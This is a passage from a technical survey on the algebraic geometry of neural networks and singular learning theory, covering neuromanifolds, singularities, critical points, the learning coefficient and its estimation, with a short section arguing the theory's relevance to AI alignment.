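This is a polynomial of degree four in three variables, with 15 coefficients, and we can no longer characterize it by the rank of a 3×3 matrix. The set of these polynomials has dimension seven, because ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ supply six numbers and A, B and C supply three, but rescaling ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ removes two. Subtracting one rescaling for each of the four hidden neurons from the network's 12 weights would give eight, which is one too many. Defining a seven-dimensional set in a 15-dimensional space takes at least eight equations, compared with one for the shallow network.

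### What the shape implies about learning

Marchetti and colleagues pair each geometric feature with a question about learning:

| Geometry | Learning |
|---|---|
| Dimension and degree | Expressivity (which functions the network can compute) and sample complexity (how many examples it needs) |
| Fibres | Identifiability (whether the function determines the weights) |
| Singularities | Smaller subnetworks and implicit bias |
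| Critical points and conserved quantities | Optimisation |

The first pairing is the best established. When the network can represent the target exactly and the labels contain no noise, each example gives one linear equation for the function's coefficients. If there are fewer examples than the dimension of the neuromanifold, infinitely many of its functions fit. If the number of examples equals the dimension, finitely many fit, and the degree limits how many. With more examples, typically only the target fits. For the two squared neurons, five examples leave at most three candidates, and a sixth typically leaves only the target.

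The saving is larger with more inputs. With 100 inputs, a general quadratic function has 5,050 coefficients, but the functions that two squared neurons can compute form a neuromanifold of dimension 199. In principle, 200 exact examples are enough to identify the function, although the argument gives no method for finding it.

For noisy data and other targets, Marchetti and colleagues use the covering number, which is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the neuromanifold. If the neuromanifold has dimension m and degree d and we restrict it to a bounded region, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order

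m log(d/ε) + C

where C depends on the surrounding space. The number of examples that suffices for learning grows in proportion to this logarithm. But the guarantee applies to a learner that always finds the best-fitting function, which gradient descent may not do.

The link between singularities and implicit bias is weaker. Marchetti and colleagues explain it using targets that lie outside the neuromanifold, where the best fit is the nearest point on the neuromanifold. For any point on a smooth part of a plane curve, the targets that have it as their nearest point all lie on one line through it. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin, and the targets that have the cusp as their nearest point fill a two-dimensional region. Every target (−a, b) with b² ≤ 2a is closer to the origin than to any other point of the curve. A randomly chosen target therefore has a nonzero probability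 of being best fitted by the singular point.

However, this depends on the kind of singularity. For two squared neurons, with the ordinary distance between matrices, the best fit to a 3×3 target comes from dropping the eigenvalue closest to zero. The result has rank one only if the target has rank one, so the best fit to a typical target is never a singular function. Any bias in this network towards functions that one neuron can compute would have to come from the training path or from a different measure of distance.

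### Two kinds of critical point

Gradient flow can stop only at a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Trager and colleagues distinguish two kinds. At a pure critical point, no small change of function within the neuromanifold alters the loss to first order. At a spurious critical point, some such change would lower the loss, but no small change in the weights produces it to first order.

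The saddle at u = v = 0 in the two-weight network uvx is spurious. If the target value of uv is 1, increasing uv would reduce the loss, but small changes to u and v don't change uv to first order. The setting u = 1, v = 0 also computes the zero function, but it isn't critical because increasing v reduces the loss to first order. If a critical point is pure, every other weight setting that computes the same function is also critical.

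A linear network with a bottleneck has pure critical points other than the best fit. Suppose the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and the hidden layer has two neurons. Among matrices of rank two, the squared distance to the target has three critical points, one for each pair of diagonal entries kept. Dropping the 1 gives the global minimum, at squared distance 1, while dropping the 2 or the 3 gives saddles, at squared distances 4 and 9.

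This distinction shows that deep linear networks can lack bad local minima for two different reasons. Trager and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex loss, any local minimum that isn't global must be pure. If the network can compute every linear function, its function space is convex, so no such minimum exists for any smooth convex loss. With a bottleneck, the function space is not convex. The absence of bad minima under squared error then depends on special properties of bounded-rank matrices, and other convex losses can produce many bad minima.

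They also count the separate pieces of the set of weights that compute a given function. The weights with uv = 1 form two disconnected branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With a second hidden neuron, the equation becomes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1 and its solutions form one connected set. In general, if the function has the highest rank the network allows, each hidden layer whose width equals that rank doubles the number of pieces.

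For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, Arjevani and colleagues find three regimes as the width grows. At first, the neuromanifold has a lower dimension than the surrounding space. It then reaches full dimension but still leaves out some functions, and finally it fills the space. The middle regime occurs with cubed neurons and two inputs, where two neurons produce the cubic polynomials with exactly one real root and three produce all cubics. With squared neurons, the neuromanifold goes directly from lower dimension to filling the space once there are as many neurons as inputs.

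When the neuromanifold has full dimension, every bad local minimum of a smooth convex loss occurs where the parametrization map loses rank, meaning that small changes in the weights produce fewer independent changes in the function than usual. So if training stops where the map has full rank, which can be checked in practice, it has reached a global minimum. But Arjevani and colleagues also prove that bad minima can exist even in very wide networks and can attract training from a set of starting weights with positive volume.

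Data affect the landscape too, because they determine how far apart two functions are. In a simple example, the neuromanifold is the circle x² + y² = 1. With ordinary distance, a typical target has two critical points on the circle, the nearest and the farthest. If squared length is 4x² + y² instead, there are four, although some may be complex. For networks with quadratic activations and Gaussian inputs, Arjevani and colleagues characterise all the critical points. They show that other input distributions, including ones with independent coordinates, generally produce exponentially more critical points. They take this as a warning against relying only on Gaussian data, as many of the exact results in the previous section do.

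If there are too few examples to determine every coefficient, the critical points may not be isolated. Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues (2025) analyse this case for squared error in *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties*. In the circle example, suppose the data determine only x. Two points fit a target of x = 0.5 perfectly, but no point fits x = 2. The best fit for x = 2 is (1, 0), a turning point where x stops increasing along the circle and starts decreasing. The turning points depend on which directions the inputs leave undetermined, not on the target, so small data sets introduce a bias that doesn't depend on the labels.

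The same paper works through a small attention layer without the usual normalisation, whose neuromanifold has five dimensions in a six-dimensional space. A typical quadratic loss that determines all six coefficients has 14 complex critical points on this neuromanifold. If the loss leaves two directions undetermined, it has four isolated critical points and a curve of critical points. Both counts exclude the neuromanifold's singularities.

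These results show where training could stop, but not which of those points it reaches or how long it takes. The only entry in Marchetti and colleagues' dictionary about how parameters move during training is the conserved quantities, and most or all of these disappear when nonlinear activations are added.

### Dimension and identifiability in deep networks

Most theorems about deep polynomial networks cover networks with activation σ(z) = zʳ and no biases. Rescaling a neuron's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by c⁻ʳ leaves the function unchanged, so each hidden neuron should reduce the dimension of the set of computable functions by one. The expected dimension is then the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, unless the surrounding space has a smaller dimension.

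Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* that this count is correct once r is large enough, provided that the input layer and all the hidden layers have at least two neurons. This settled a 2019 conjecture by Kileel, Trager and Bruna. Finkel and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a network that has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. They choose six test inputs and calculate how the six outputs respond to changes in six of the weights. The determinant of the resulting matrix is zero for r = 1 and r = 2 and nonzero for every larger whole number. The neuromanifold has dimension three for r = 1, five for r = 2 and six from r = 3 onwards. It loses a dimension at r = 2 because the hidden neurons can be mixed without changing the function, which is possible for squares but not for higher powers.

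Their general bound is far more conservative. It guarantees the expected dimension for this network only when r exceeds 37, and for networks with hidden layers of up to 100 neurons only when r exceeds 236,413. If all layers have the same width, however, they prove that any r of at least two is enough.

*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the conclusion about dimension to a stronger one about identifiability. If D is the width of the widest layer after the input and r exceeds 4D(D − 1), the function determines all the weights up to rescaling and swapping neurons. The only exceptions are weight settings with neurons that one could remove. For D = 100, the condition is r > 39,600.

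Convolutional networks have a simpler geometry. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) studies such networks with σ(z) = zʳ for any r ≥ 2. If we ignore the rescaling of whole filters, almost every function comes from exactly one setting of the weights, and every other nonzero function comes from finitely many. The map from weights to functions also has full rank wherever no filter is zero.

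These facts lead to exact formulas for dimension and degree. For squared activations and filters of size three, the formulas give:

| Layers | Dimension | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | 7 | 5,760 |
| 4 | 9 | 10,321,920 |

The dimension grows linearly with depth, while the degree grows faster than exponentially. Shahverdi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why depth is useful, because the network has few degrees of freedom but its functions wind through much of the surrounding space. The degree adds little to the bound on the covering number because it enters only through its logarithm. The constant C may add more, because the surrounding space also grows quickly with depth.

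Shahverdi and colleagues also prove that these networks have no spurious critical points except where they compute the zero function. All the other singularities are points where the neuromanifold crosses itself, and they correspond to networks with smaller filters. For a typical target and large data set, none of these crossings is a critical point of the squared error, so training would not stop there.

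The paper also gives an upper bound on the number of critical points, counting points that differ only by rescaling as one. The bound grows faster than exponentially with depth. It includes complex critical points and doesn't distinguish minima from saddles.

### Subnetworks and exceptional singularities

Smaller networks matter more in fully connected networks. Kohn and colleagues call a neuron inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are a multiple of another neuron's in the same layer. For example, the second neuron in 5(x + y)² + 3(2x + 2y)² is redundant, and a single neuron can compute the same function, 17(x + y)². A subnetwork is a weight setting with at least one inactive or redundant neuron.

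Their main theorem is that if r is large enough, the parametrization map loses rank exactly at the subnetworks. It is easy to show that the map loses rank at subnetworks. If a neuron is inactive because its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the function, so small changes in the weights produce fewer independent changes in the function.

For the other direction, suppose the map loses rank at a setting where every neuron is needed. Then some change in the weights, other than a rescaling, leaves the function the same to first order. Writing this out gives a sum of terms equal to zero, where each term contains a high power of some neuron's polynomial. Mason's theorem, a proved polynomial analogue of the *abc* conjecture about whole numbers, limits how such sums can cancel and rules out the cancellation if the powers are high enough.

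For L weight matrices, the theorem requires

r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1)

The proof requires r to exceed 36 for a network with two outputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. For a network of the same depth with 100 neurons per layer, r must exceed 882 million. The equivalence may hold for much smaller r.

Kohn and colleagues interpret the theorem as a mathematical view of why trained networks tend towards simple functions. At a subnetwork, more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged to first order. Gradient flow never moves along these directions, so the architecture constrains training more tightly near subnetworks. But this constraint doesn't show that training moves towards a subnetwork, and Kohn and colleagues say that their analysis is not dynamical. The learning coefficient, which the next section explains, connects the same loss of rank to Bayesian learning.

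Their theorem is about where the map from weights to functions loses rank, but the set of functions can have singularities for other reasons. In every case that geometers had fully worked out, the singularities came from subnetworks, but no one knew whether this held in general. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, found that some singularities do not come from subnetworks.

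The smallest example in that paper has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squared neurons each, and two outputs. Let u = x² + y² and v = x² − y², and consider the function with outputs u² and v². The network can compute it in at least two ways with real weights:

- The first hidden layer receives x and y before squaring, and the second receives u and v. The outputs are u² and v².
- The first layer receives x + y and x − y, and the second receives u and 2xy. The outputs are u² and u² − (2xy)², which equals v².

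A third way uses complex weights. Rescaling or swapping neurons does not turn one way into another, and no neuron is inactive or redundant.

The network has 12 weights, and four independent rescalings of them leave its function unchanged, so its neuromanifold has dimension eight, inside a ten-dimensional space. Near each of the weight settings, the map from weights to functions has rank eight, and its image is a smooth eight-dimensional sheet. The tangent spaces of the two real sheets differ and together span at least nine dimensions, so the neuromanifold crosses itself at this function. No subnetwork can compute the function or get arbitrarily close to it, because removing a neuron from any hidden layer of this network makes the two outputs proportional, and u² and v² are not proportional.

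Graziani used exact computer algebra to confirm the same kind of crossing in 19 architectures with two successive squared layers, of widths from two to seven. A network with three inputs, one hidden layer of 14 neurons and the activation z⁸ also has an exceptional singularity, so depth isn't essential.

The paper proves that, in fully connected networks where every neuron can be put to use, such singularities have only three possible sources. The map can lose rank, a function can have several separate families of weights (as in the example), or the weights can run off to infinity while the function converges. Two cubed neurons illustrate the last possibility:

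((x + ty)³ − x³)/t = 3x²y + 3txy² + t²y³

As t shrinks, the function approaches 3x²y, but the outgoing weights 1/t and −1/t grow without limit. Two neurons with cubic activations can approximate 3x²y arbitrarily closely but can't compute it exactly, so no finite weights give a best fit to this target.

The crossing in the smallest example relies on the identity u² − v² = (2xy)², a relation among three squares. For r ≥ 3, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials rules out the corresponding identity. Graziani conjectures that exceptional singularities disappear for large r in architectures without superfluous linear or one-neuron layers.

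It is an open question whether these singularities affect training. Near either real setting of the weights, gradient flow follows one smooth sheet, and the other sheet doesn't affect the gradient there. The crossing therefore gives no obvious reason for training to slow down or favour simple functions. Subnetworks, by contrast, are critical points of the training loss for a substantial share of possible data sets under certain conditions, as shown in earlier work that Graziani cites.

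### Activations that are not polynomials

This analysis assumes polynomial activations, which practical networks rarely use. Marchetti and colleagues respond in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* that polynomials can approximate any continuous activation arbitrarily closely on a bounded interval. If the inputs and weights are bounded, so is the input to each neuron, and the neuromanifold of a polynomial network can therefore come arbitrarily close to that of a tanh or ReLU network.

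This works well for covering numbers, which change little when a set moves slightly, and Zhang and Kileel have used it to derive bounds for ReLU networks. It is much less convincing for singularities. The curve y² = x³ + ε is smooth for every nonzero ε, but as ε shrinks, the curve gets arbitrarily close within any bounded region to y² = x³, which has a cusp. A close approximation to a neuromanifold therefore may not have the same singularities. Kohn and colleagues' theorem also applies only to activations that are single powers, while a polynomial that approximates tanh closely has many terms. Kohn and colleagues call it a "meta-belief" of the field that generic polynomial activations are representative of sufficiently general non-polynomial ones.

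Grosdos, Robeva and Zubkov (2025) point out in *Algebraic Geometry of Rational Neural Networks* that the usual tools don't apply to a continuous activation that isn't a polynomial, because the surrounding space is infinite-dimensional. One way around this is to look only at the network's predictions on a finite data set, which form a finite list of numbers. Grosdos and colleagues instead use the activation 1/x, which makes the output a fraction of two polynomials of limited degree, and treat the coefficients of the numerator and denominator as coordinates.

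With two inputs, two such neurons and one output, the network computes fractions with a linear numerator and a quadratic denominator. For example,

1/(x + y) + 1/(x − y) = 2x/(x² − y²)

The denominator is always a product of two linear factors with real coefficients. If it is C₂₀x² + C₁₁xy + C₀₂y², then C₁₁² − 4C₂₀C₀₂ ≥ 0, so the network can't compute x/(x² + y²), for which that quantity is −4. Grosdos and colleagues determine the dimension of the neuromanifold for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks with two neurons in every layer except possibly the last, they bound the dimension and determine when the functions fill the surrounding space, except for restrictions given by inequalities. These results don't describe training, and the activation becomes infinite at zero.

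ReLU networks are closer to algebra than tanh networks because their outputs are piecewise polynomial in the weights. Tropical geometry can describe them without approximation. It replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition, so the polynomial ax² + bx + c becomes

max(a + 2x, b + x, c)

A tropical polynomial is a convex piecewise linear function, and ReLU, max(x, 0), is a simple example. Because tropical division is subtraction, the tropical counterpart of a fraction is a difference of two such functions, such as min(x, 0) = x − max(x, 0). With enough layers, ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function. Questions about a network's linear pieces then become questions about polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, and researchers have begun to use this to describe the fibres of ReLU networks.

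Those fibres are more complicated than in the polynomial case. A second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(−ReLU(x)) outputs zero for every x, even though none of its weights is zero, and it still does so if its weights change slightly. Removing it would change nothing, yet it may count as neither inactive nor redundant under the definitions for monomial networks. Kohn and colleagues therefore warn that their equivalence between subnetworks and loss of rank might not hold for ReLU.

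## Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

The algebraic work in the previous section extends singular learning theory, as Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge. Sumio Watanabe has developed this theory for more than two decades, using algebraic geometry to work out how a Bayesian learner behaves when many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, replaces half the parameter count as the measure of a model's effective complexity. Researchers know λ exactly for deep linear networks and a few nonlinear ones, and they estimate it in larger networks by sampling.

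### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Neural networks are singular because rescaling or rotating their hidden layers, or adjusting spare neurons, can leave the output unchanged.

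To see what goes wrong, consider how a Bayesian learner scores a model. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss of the weights w on n examples and φ(w) the prior. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is the squared error apart from constants. The free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

and a lower value means that the model as a whole gave the data a higher probability. For a regular model with d parameters and best setting w₀, the free energy is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n. The second term penalises complexity, and each parameter adds the same amount to it. Watanabe's formula also covers singular models:

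Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

The whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 for a regular model.

Both numbers come from a volume. The factor exp(−nLₙ(w)) is close to its maximum where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than about 1/n, and it falls off quickly elsewhere. The integral therefore depends mainly on the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose excess loss is below ε, evaluated at ε = 1/n. Watanabe showed that for small ε this volume has the form

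V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

and minus its logarithm gives the last terms of the free energy. In a regular model the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. A smaller λ means that more settings are nearly as good as the best one. Lau and colleagues also express this in bits: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε takes about λ more bits to specify the low-loss region.

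λ also affects prediction. When one more example arrives, λ log n grows by about λ/n, which is roughly the average extra loss of the learner's next prediction compared with the best possible one. A singular network with a million weights can therefore need far fewer examples than its size suggests.

### Two weights fitted to zero

The network uvx from earlier sections shows how this works. If the target is zero, the excess loss is u²v² apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect λ. Restrict both weights to the range from −1 to 1. The low-loss settings are those with |uv| ≤ √ε, and they form a cross around the two axes with area

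V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is ½ and the logarithm appears once, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters, such as one with excess loss u² + v², has a disc of area πε and λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the cross covers 5.6% of the square and the disc covers 0.008%. Making ε 100 times smaller divides the cross's area by about 7 and the disc's by 100. With 10,000 examples, the logarithmic terms in the free energy total 9.2 for the regular model and 2.4 for uv.

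Most of this difference would remain without the point where the axes cross, which raises the multiplicity m but doesn't change λ. If the target is 1 instead of 0, the best settings form the smooth curve uv = 1. The loss rises away from this curve but is constant along it, so λ is still ½ and m is 1.

A lower λ requires a flatter loss. A single neuron with a squared activation, incoming weight a and outgoing weight b computes ba²x². When the target is zero, its excess loss is b²a⁴, again up to a constant factor. Near a = 0 the loss rises only with the fourth power of a, so λ falls to ¼.

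### How resolution of singularities gives λ

These exponents are easy to find when the excess loss is a product of powers. Suppose that it equals w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂)⋯ and that the volume element contains the factors |w₁|^h₁ |w₂|^h₂⋯. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios

(hⱼ + 1) / (2kⱼ)

and m is the number of coordinates that tie for the smallest. For u²v², both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, which gives ½ twice. For b²a⁴ the ratios are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

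A change of coordinates turns the regular loss u² + v² into a product. Setting u = s and v = st gives s²(1 + t²), and du dv becomes |s| ds dt. The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. With k = 1 and h = 1 for s, the ratio is 1, as expected. The same substitution with u and v swapped covers the directions that this one misses.

Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of coordinates, called a resolution of singularities, always exist for an analytic function. Since the k's and h's are whole numbers, λ is always a fraction. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, explains that these coordinates are hard to find for learning models because the models' singularities are not isolated and the usual shortcuts fail.

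### Deep linear networks

Aoyagi nevertheless found λ and m for deep linear networks of every depth and width in 2024. The original formula is complicated, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that λ is simply half the codimension of the set of best weight settings. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of that set. For uv = 0, the set consists of two lines in a plane, so the codimension is 1 and λ = ½.

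For any analytic model, λ is at most half the codimension, and for deep linear networks it always equals half the codimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call these networks "mildly singular". The squared neuron's best settings also form two lines, so its upper limit is ½, but its λ is only ¼.

For networks made of 10×10 matrices, their formula gives the following values:

| Weight matrices | Half the number of weights | λ if the target is zero | λ if the target is invertible |
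|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 50 |

Aoyagi considers the decrease in λ with depth one theoretical reason that deep linear networks work well. The table shows that this reason applies only when the target has low rank, and here the decrease stops at ten matrices. If the target uses every direction, extra matrices do not change λ. The deepest network has 9,900 more weights than the shallowest, but in both cases the extra weights do not increase the complexity penalty.

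### Nonlinear networks and singular points

Exact values of λ are much rarer for networks with nonlinear activation functions. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions according to which neurons are active. The network is linear on each region, and λ becomes a sum of values from the linear formula, one for each group of neurons. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ, also for networks with one hidden layer (the "three layers" include the input).

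Kohn and colleagues proved that, for deep networks with activation zʳ and large enough r, the parametrization map loses rank exactly at the subnetworks. This also suggests that λ should be low there. They approximate λ as half the rank of the map, which is correct where the excess loss is exactly quadratic. Under this approximation, a lower rank means a lower λ. They don't calculate λ exactly, and the approximation can fail where the rank drops. For the squared neuron at a = 0, the rank is zero, so the approximation gives λ = 0, but the true value is ¼.

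λ does not fall at every singularity of the neuromanifold, as Graziani proved in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (2026). The result concerns the exceptional singularities of the previous section. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings that leave the function unchanged. If the map has rank d at every real weight setting that computes the singular function, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as at an ordinary point.

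In the smallest example from that section, with 12 weights and four rescalings, λ at the crossing is (12 − 4)/2 = 4, the same as for a typical function of that network. This is because λ depends on the volume of good settings near each point in weight space. Two families of real weights compute the function, and near either one the map from weights to functions looks like a projection onto a smooth sheet. The two sheets meet only in function space, so neither family affects the volume around the other.

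λ does fall if the map loses rank. Graziani shows that where the rank drops to r and no neuron is superfluous, λ is at most (d + r)/4. With d = 8 and r = 7, that is 3.75 instead of 4. Conversely, λ can fall where the neuromanifold has no singularity at all. The squared neuron's functions ba²x² form a straight line, which is smooth everywhere, but λ is ½ at every nonzero function and ¼ at zero. A low λ is therefore evidence about the map from weights to functions, and only indirectly about the shape of the set of functions.

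Together, the two results imply that λ equals d/2 for every function that subnetworks can neither compute nor approximate arbitrarily closely, provided that the activation degree is above Kohn and colleagues' very high threshold and the weights are confined to a bounded region. In these networks, a λ below d/2 therefore indicates that a smaller subnetwork can compute the function or approximate it arbitrarily closely.

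### Estimating λ in a trained network

No one can resolve the singularities of a large language model, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ near one setting w\* of the weights, usually where training stopped. This local learning coefficient uses only the volume of low-loss settings close to w\*. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss near w\* − loss at w\*)

The average is over a random path that starts at w\*. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics generates each step of the path by combining the gradient on a small batch of examples, a pull back towards w\* and random noise. With 10,000 examples, n/log n is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

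This works because, at the level of noise used, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the estimate. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing. In a regular model, all d directions are quadratic, so the total is d/2.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss did not show this difference because it reached zero in most runs.

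Other researchers have tracked the estimate during training. In a small model that Zhongtian Chen and co-authors studied in 2023, the loss fell while the estimated λ rose, both in steps. Hoogland and co-authors used changes in the estimate to detect stages in the development of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Later work has estimated coefficients for individual attention heads. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the estimator to transformers to relate λ to how compressible they are.

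The estimates have known errors. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the smallest λ among all the best settings, which is only a lower bound on λ at the setting tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore built deep linear networks whose local λ is known exactly. Every sampler they tried could be accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of the standard sampler diverged at the step sizes where its average error was small. The standard sampler also underestimated λ at the most degenerate settings. A version that adapts its step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes but overestimated λ at less degenerate settings, which they could test only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

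There is also no proof that the samplers converge. The usual guarantees require gradients that grow no faster than linearly, but the loss of a network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so this condition fails when N is 2 or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open theoretical problem to explain why the estimates succeed.

The practical danger is greater in a language model, where nobody knows the true λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the standard sampler can return plausible but inaccurate values without warning, whereas their preferred version fails visibly when its step size is too large. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) studied sudden changes, such as a network's late switch from memorising to generalising. It had to tune the sampler to keep it numerically stable, with step sizes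 ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003. It is therefore safer to compare similar networks measured in the same way than to rely on absolute values.

Estimates made during training can also be unreliable because the theory applies at a local minimum, and the weights may still be moving toward lower loss. If the random path finds a lower loss than it started with, the formula can give a negative estimate, although the true λ cannot be negative.

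### Bayesian learning and gradient training

The main objection to this theory is that networks are not trained by Bayesian inference. The free-energy formula describes where posterior probability concentrates as n grows, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. For example, if the two-weight network has a target of zero and starts at u = 0.5 and v = 0.4, gradient flow keeps u² − v² at 0.09, so training ends at u = 0.3 and v = 0. The posterior doesn't depend on where training starts, and it concentrates slowly around the origin, where the multiplicity is highest.

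Larger networks can differ from the posterior in more important ways. In the work of Barbier and colleagues described earlier, both Adam and a randomly started sampler got stuck at a poor solution, and the sampler stayed there even when the posterior overwhelmingly favoured a better one. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi say that their results on deep linear networks have no direct bearing on training dynamics.

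One reply is that λ is defined purely geometrically. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks around a point, whichever algorithm reached that point. This justifies using λ to describe a trained network, but not to predict where training will go. The ResNet18 results suggest that the description is informative.

For that, the theory's supporters rely on a prediction about order. Suppose one region of weight space has a slightly higher loss than another but a lower λ. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favours the simpler region as long as

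n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

and the more accurate region after that. If the λs differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider the hypothesis that gradient training behaves similarly, with more training steps playing the part of more examples.

They cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and co-authors as support. Small transformers learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. As predicted, training first approached a solution that generalised to new problems and had a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training problems and had a higher estimate. But a match in one synthetic task doesn't show why gradient training should follow the posterior, or how many training steps correspond to a given number of examples.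 Lau and colleagues hope the same competition between fit and complexity will explain the movement from saddle to saddle in deep linear networks, where current theories need a different measure of complexity for each case. Nobody has yet derived such an explanation from the equations of gradient flow.

### The case for relevance to alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, needs this kind of theory. Most current alignment methods shape the training data, for example by fine-tuning a model on good behaviour. Two networks can perform equally well on that data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Testing alone may not reveal which of the two networks training has produced.

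Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that follows them faithfully may have a higher λ than a shortcut that gives the right answer in nearly all the training examples. By the inequality, a Bayesian learner with finite data could then prefer the shortcut even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit. But in Carroll and co-authors' experiment the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a low λ is not good or bad in itself.

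Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It depends on the disputed link between the posterior and gradient training, and on misaligned solutions having a lower λ, which they argue is plausible but do not measure. They also discuss the view that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for building capable models. They reply that engineers built early steam engines without much theory but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures. The opposing view is that the degree of understanding that safety requires is unattainable, and they concede that this may be true.

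Reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty because a model's actions affect the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the local learning coefficient to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the practical value of λ as an open question. It asks whether the loss and the local learning coefficient could together distinguish the phases of a training run, and whether changes in the coefficient could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. It also asks whether susceptibilities, related quantities from singular learning theory, could show what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. AISI is interested in these questions because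 developers who could forecast that a model was about to acquire a harmful tendency could change the training run before the harm was done and the money spent.

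## Checking whether a simplified model predicts a real network

To forecast how a real model will change during training, it isn't enough to have a theory that works in simplified models. Someone has to check the theory against the real network, and two training curves that look alike prove very little. A stricter check has five steps:

1. Name the quantity that the simplified model predicts, and decide how to measure it.
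2. List the assumptions that the real network breaks.
3. Fix the prediction before taking the measurement.
4. Vary the width, the depth and the scale of the starting weights, and train several networks at each setting.
5. Work out what a simpler explanation would have predicted.

### How a check can mislead

It is hard to test whether two networks learn similar representations without first defining how to measure similarity. Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gröger and co-authors in which whether large models appeared to converge on the same representations depended on the measure. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results may pick one that gives the result they hoped for.

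A simplifying assumption that real networks violate can be harmless in some settings and reverse the result in others. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared ReLU and linear networks on artificial languages, measuring the overlap within their learned representations. In wide layers, both had less overlap than chance. In narrow layers, the ReLU networks had more than chance, while the linear ones still had far less. A linear model checked only against wide ReLU networks would therefore have seemed reliable. Single runs can also be misleading. At width 8, two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in how strongly the representation depended on individual items, compared with 0.16 at width 32.

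Testing at many widths gives little evidence about the effects of depth. *Extending μP* (2026) applied maximal-update scaling to several training algorithms and found it quite stable as width grew. As depth grew, the best learning rate settled for AdamW and Sophia but kept fluctuating for ADOPT, LAMB and Shampoo.

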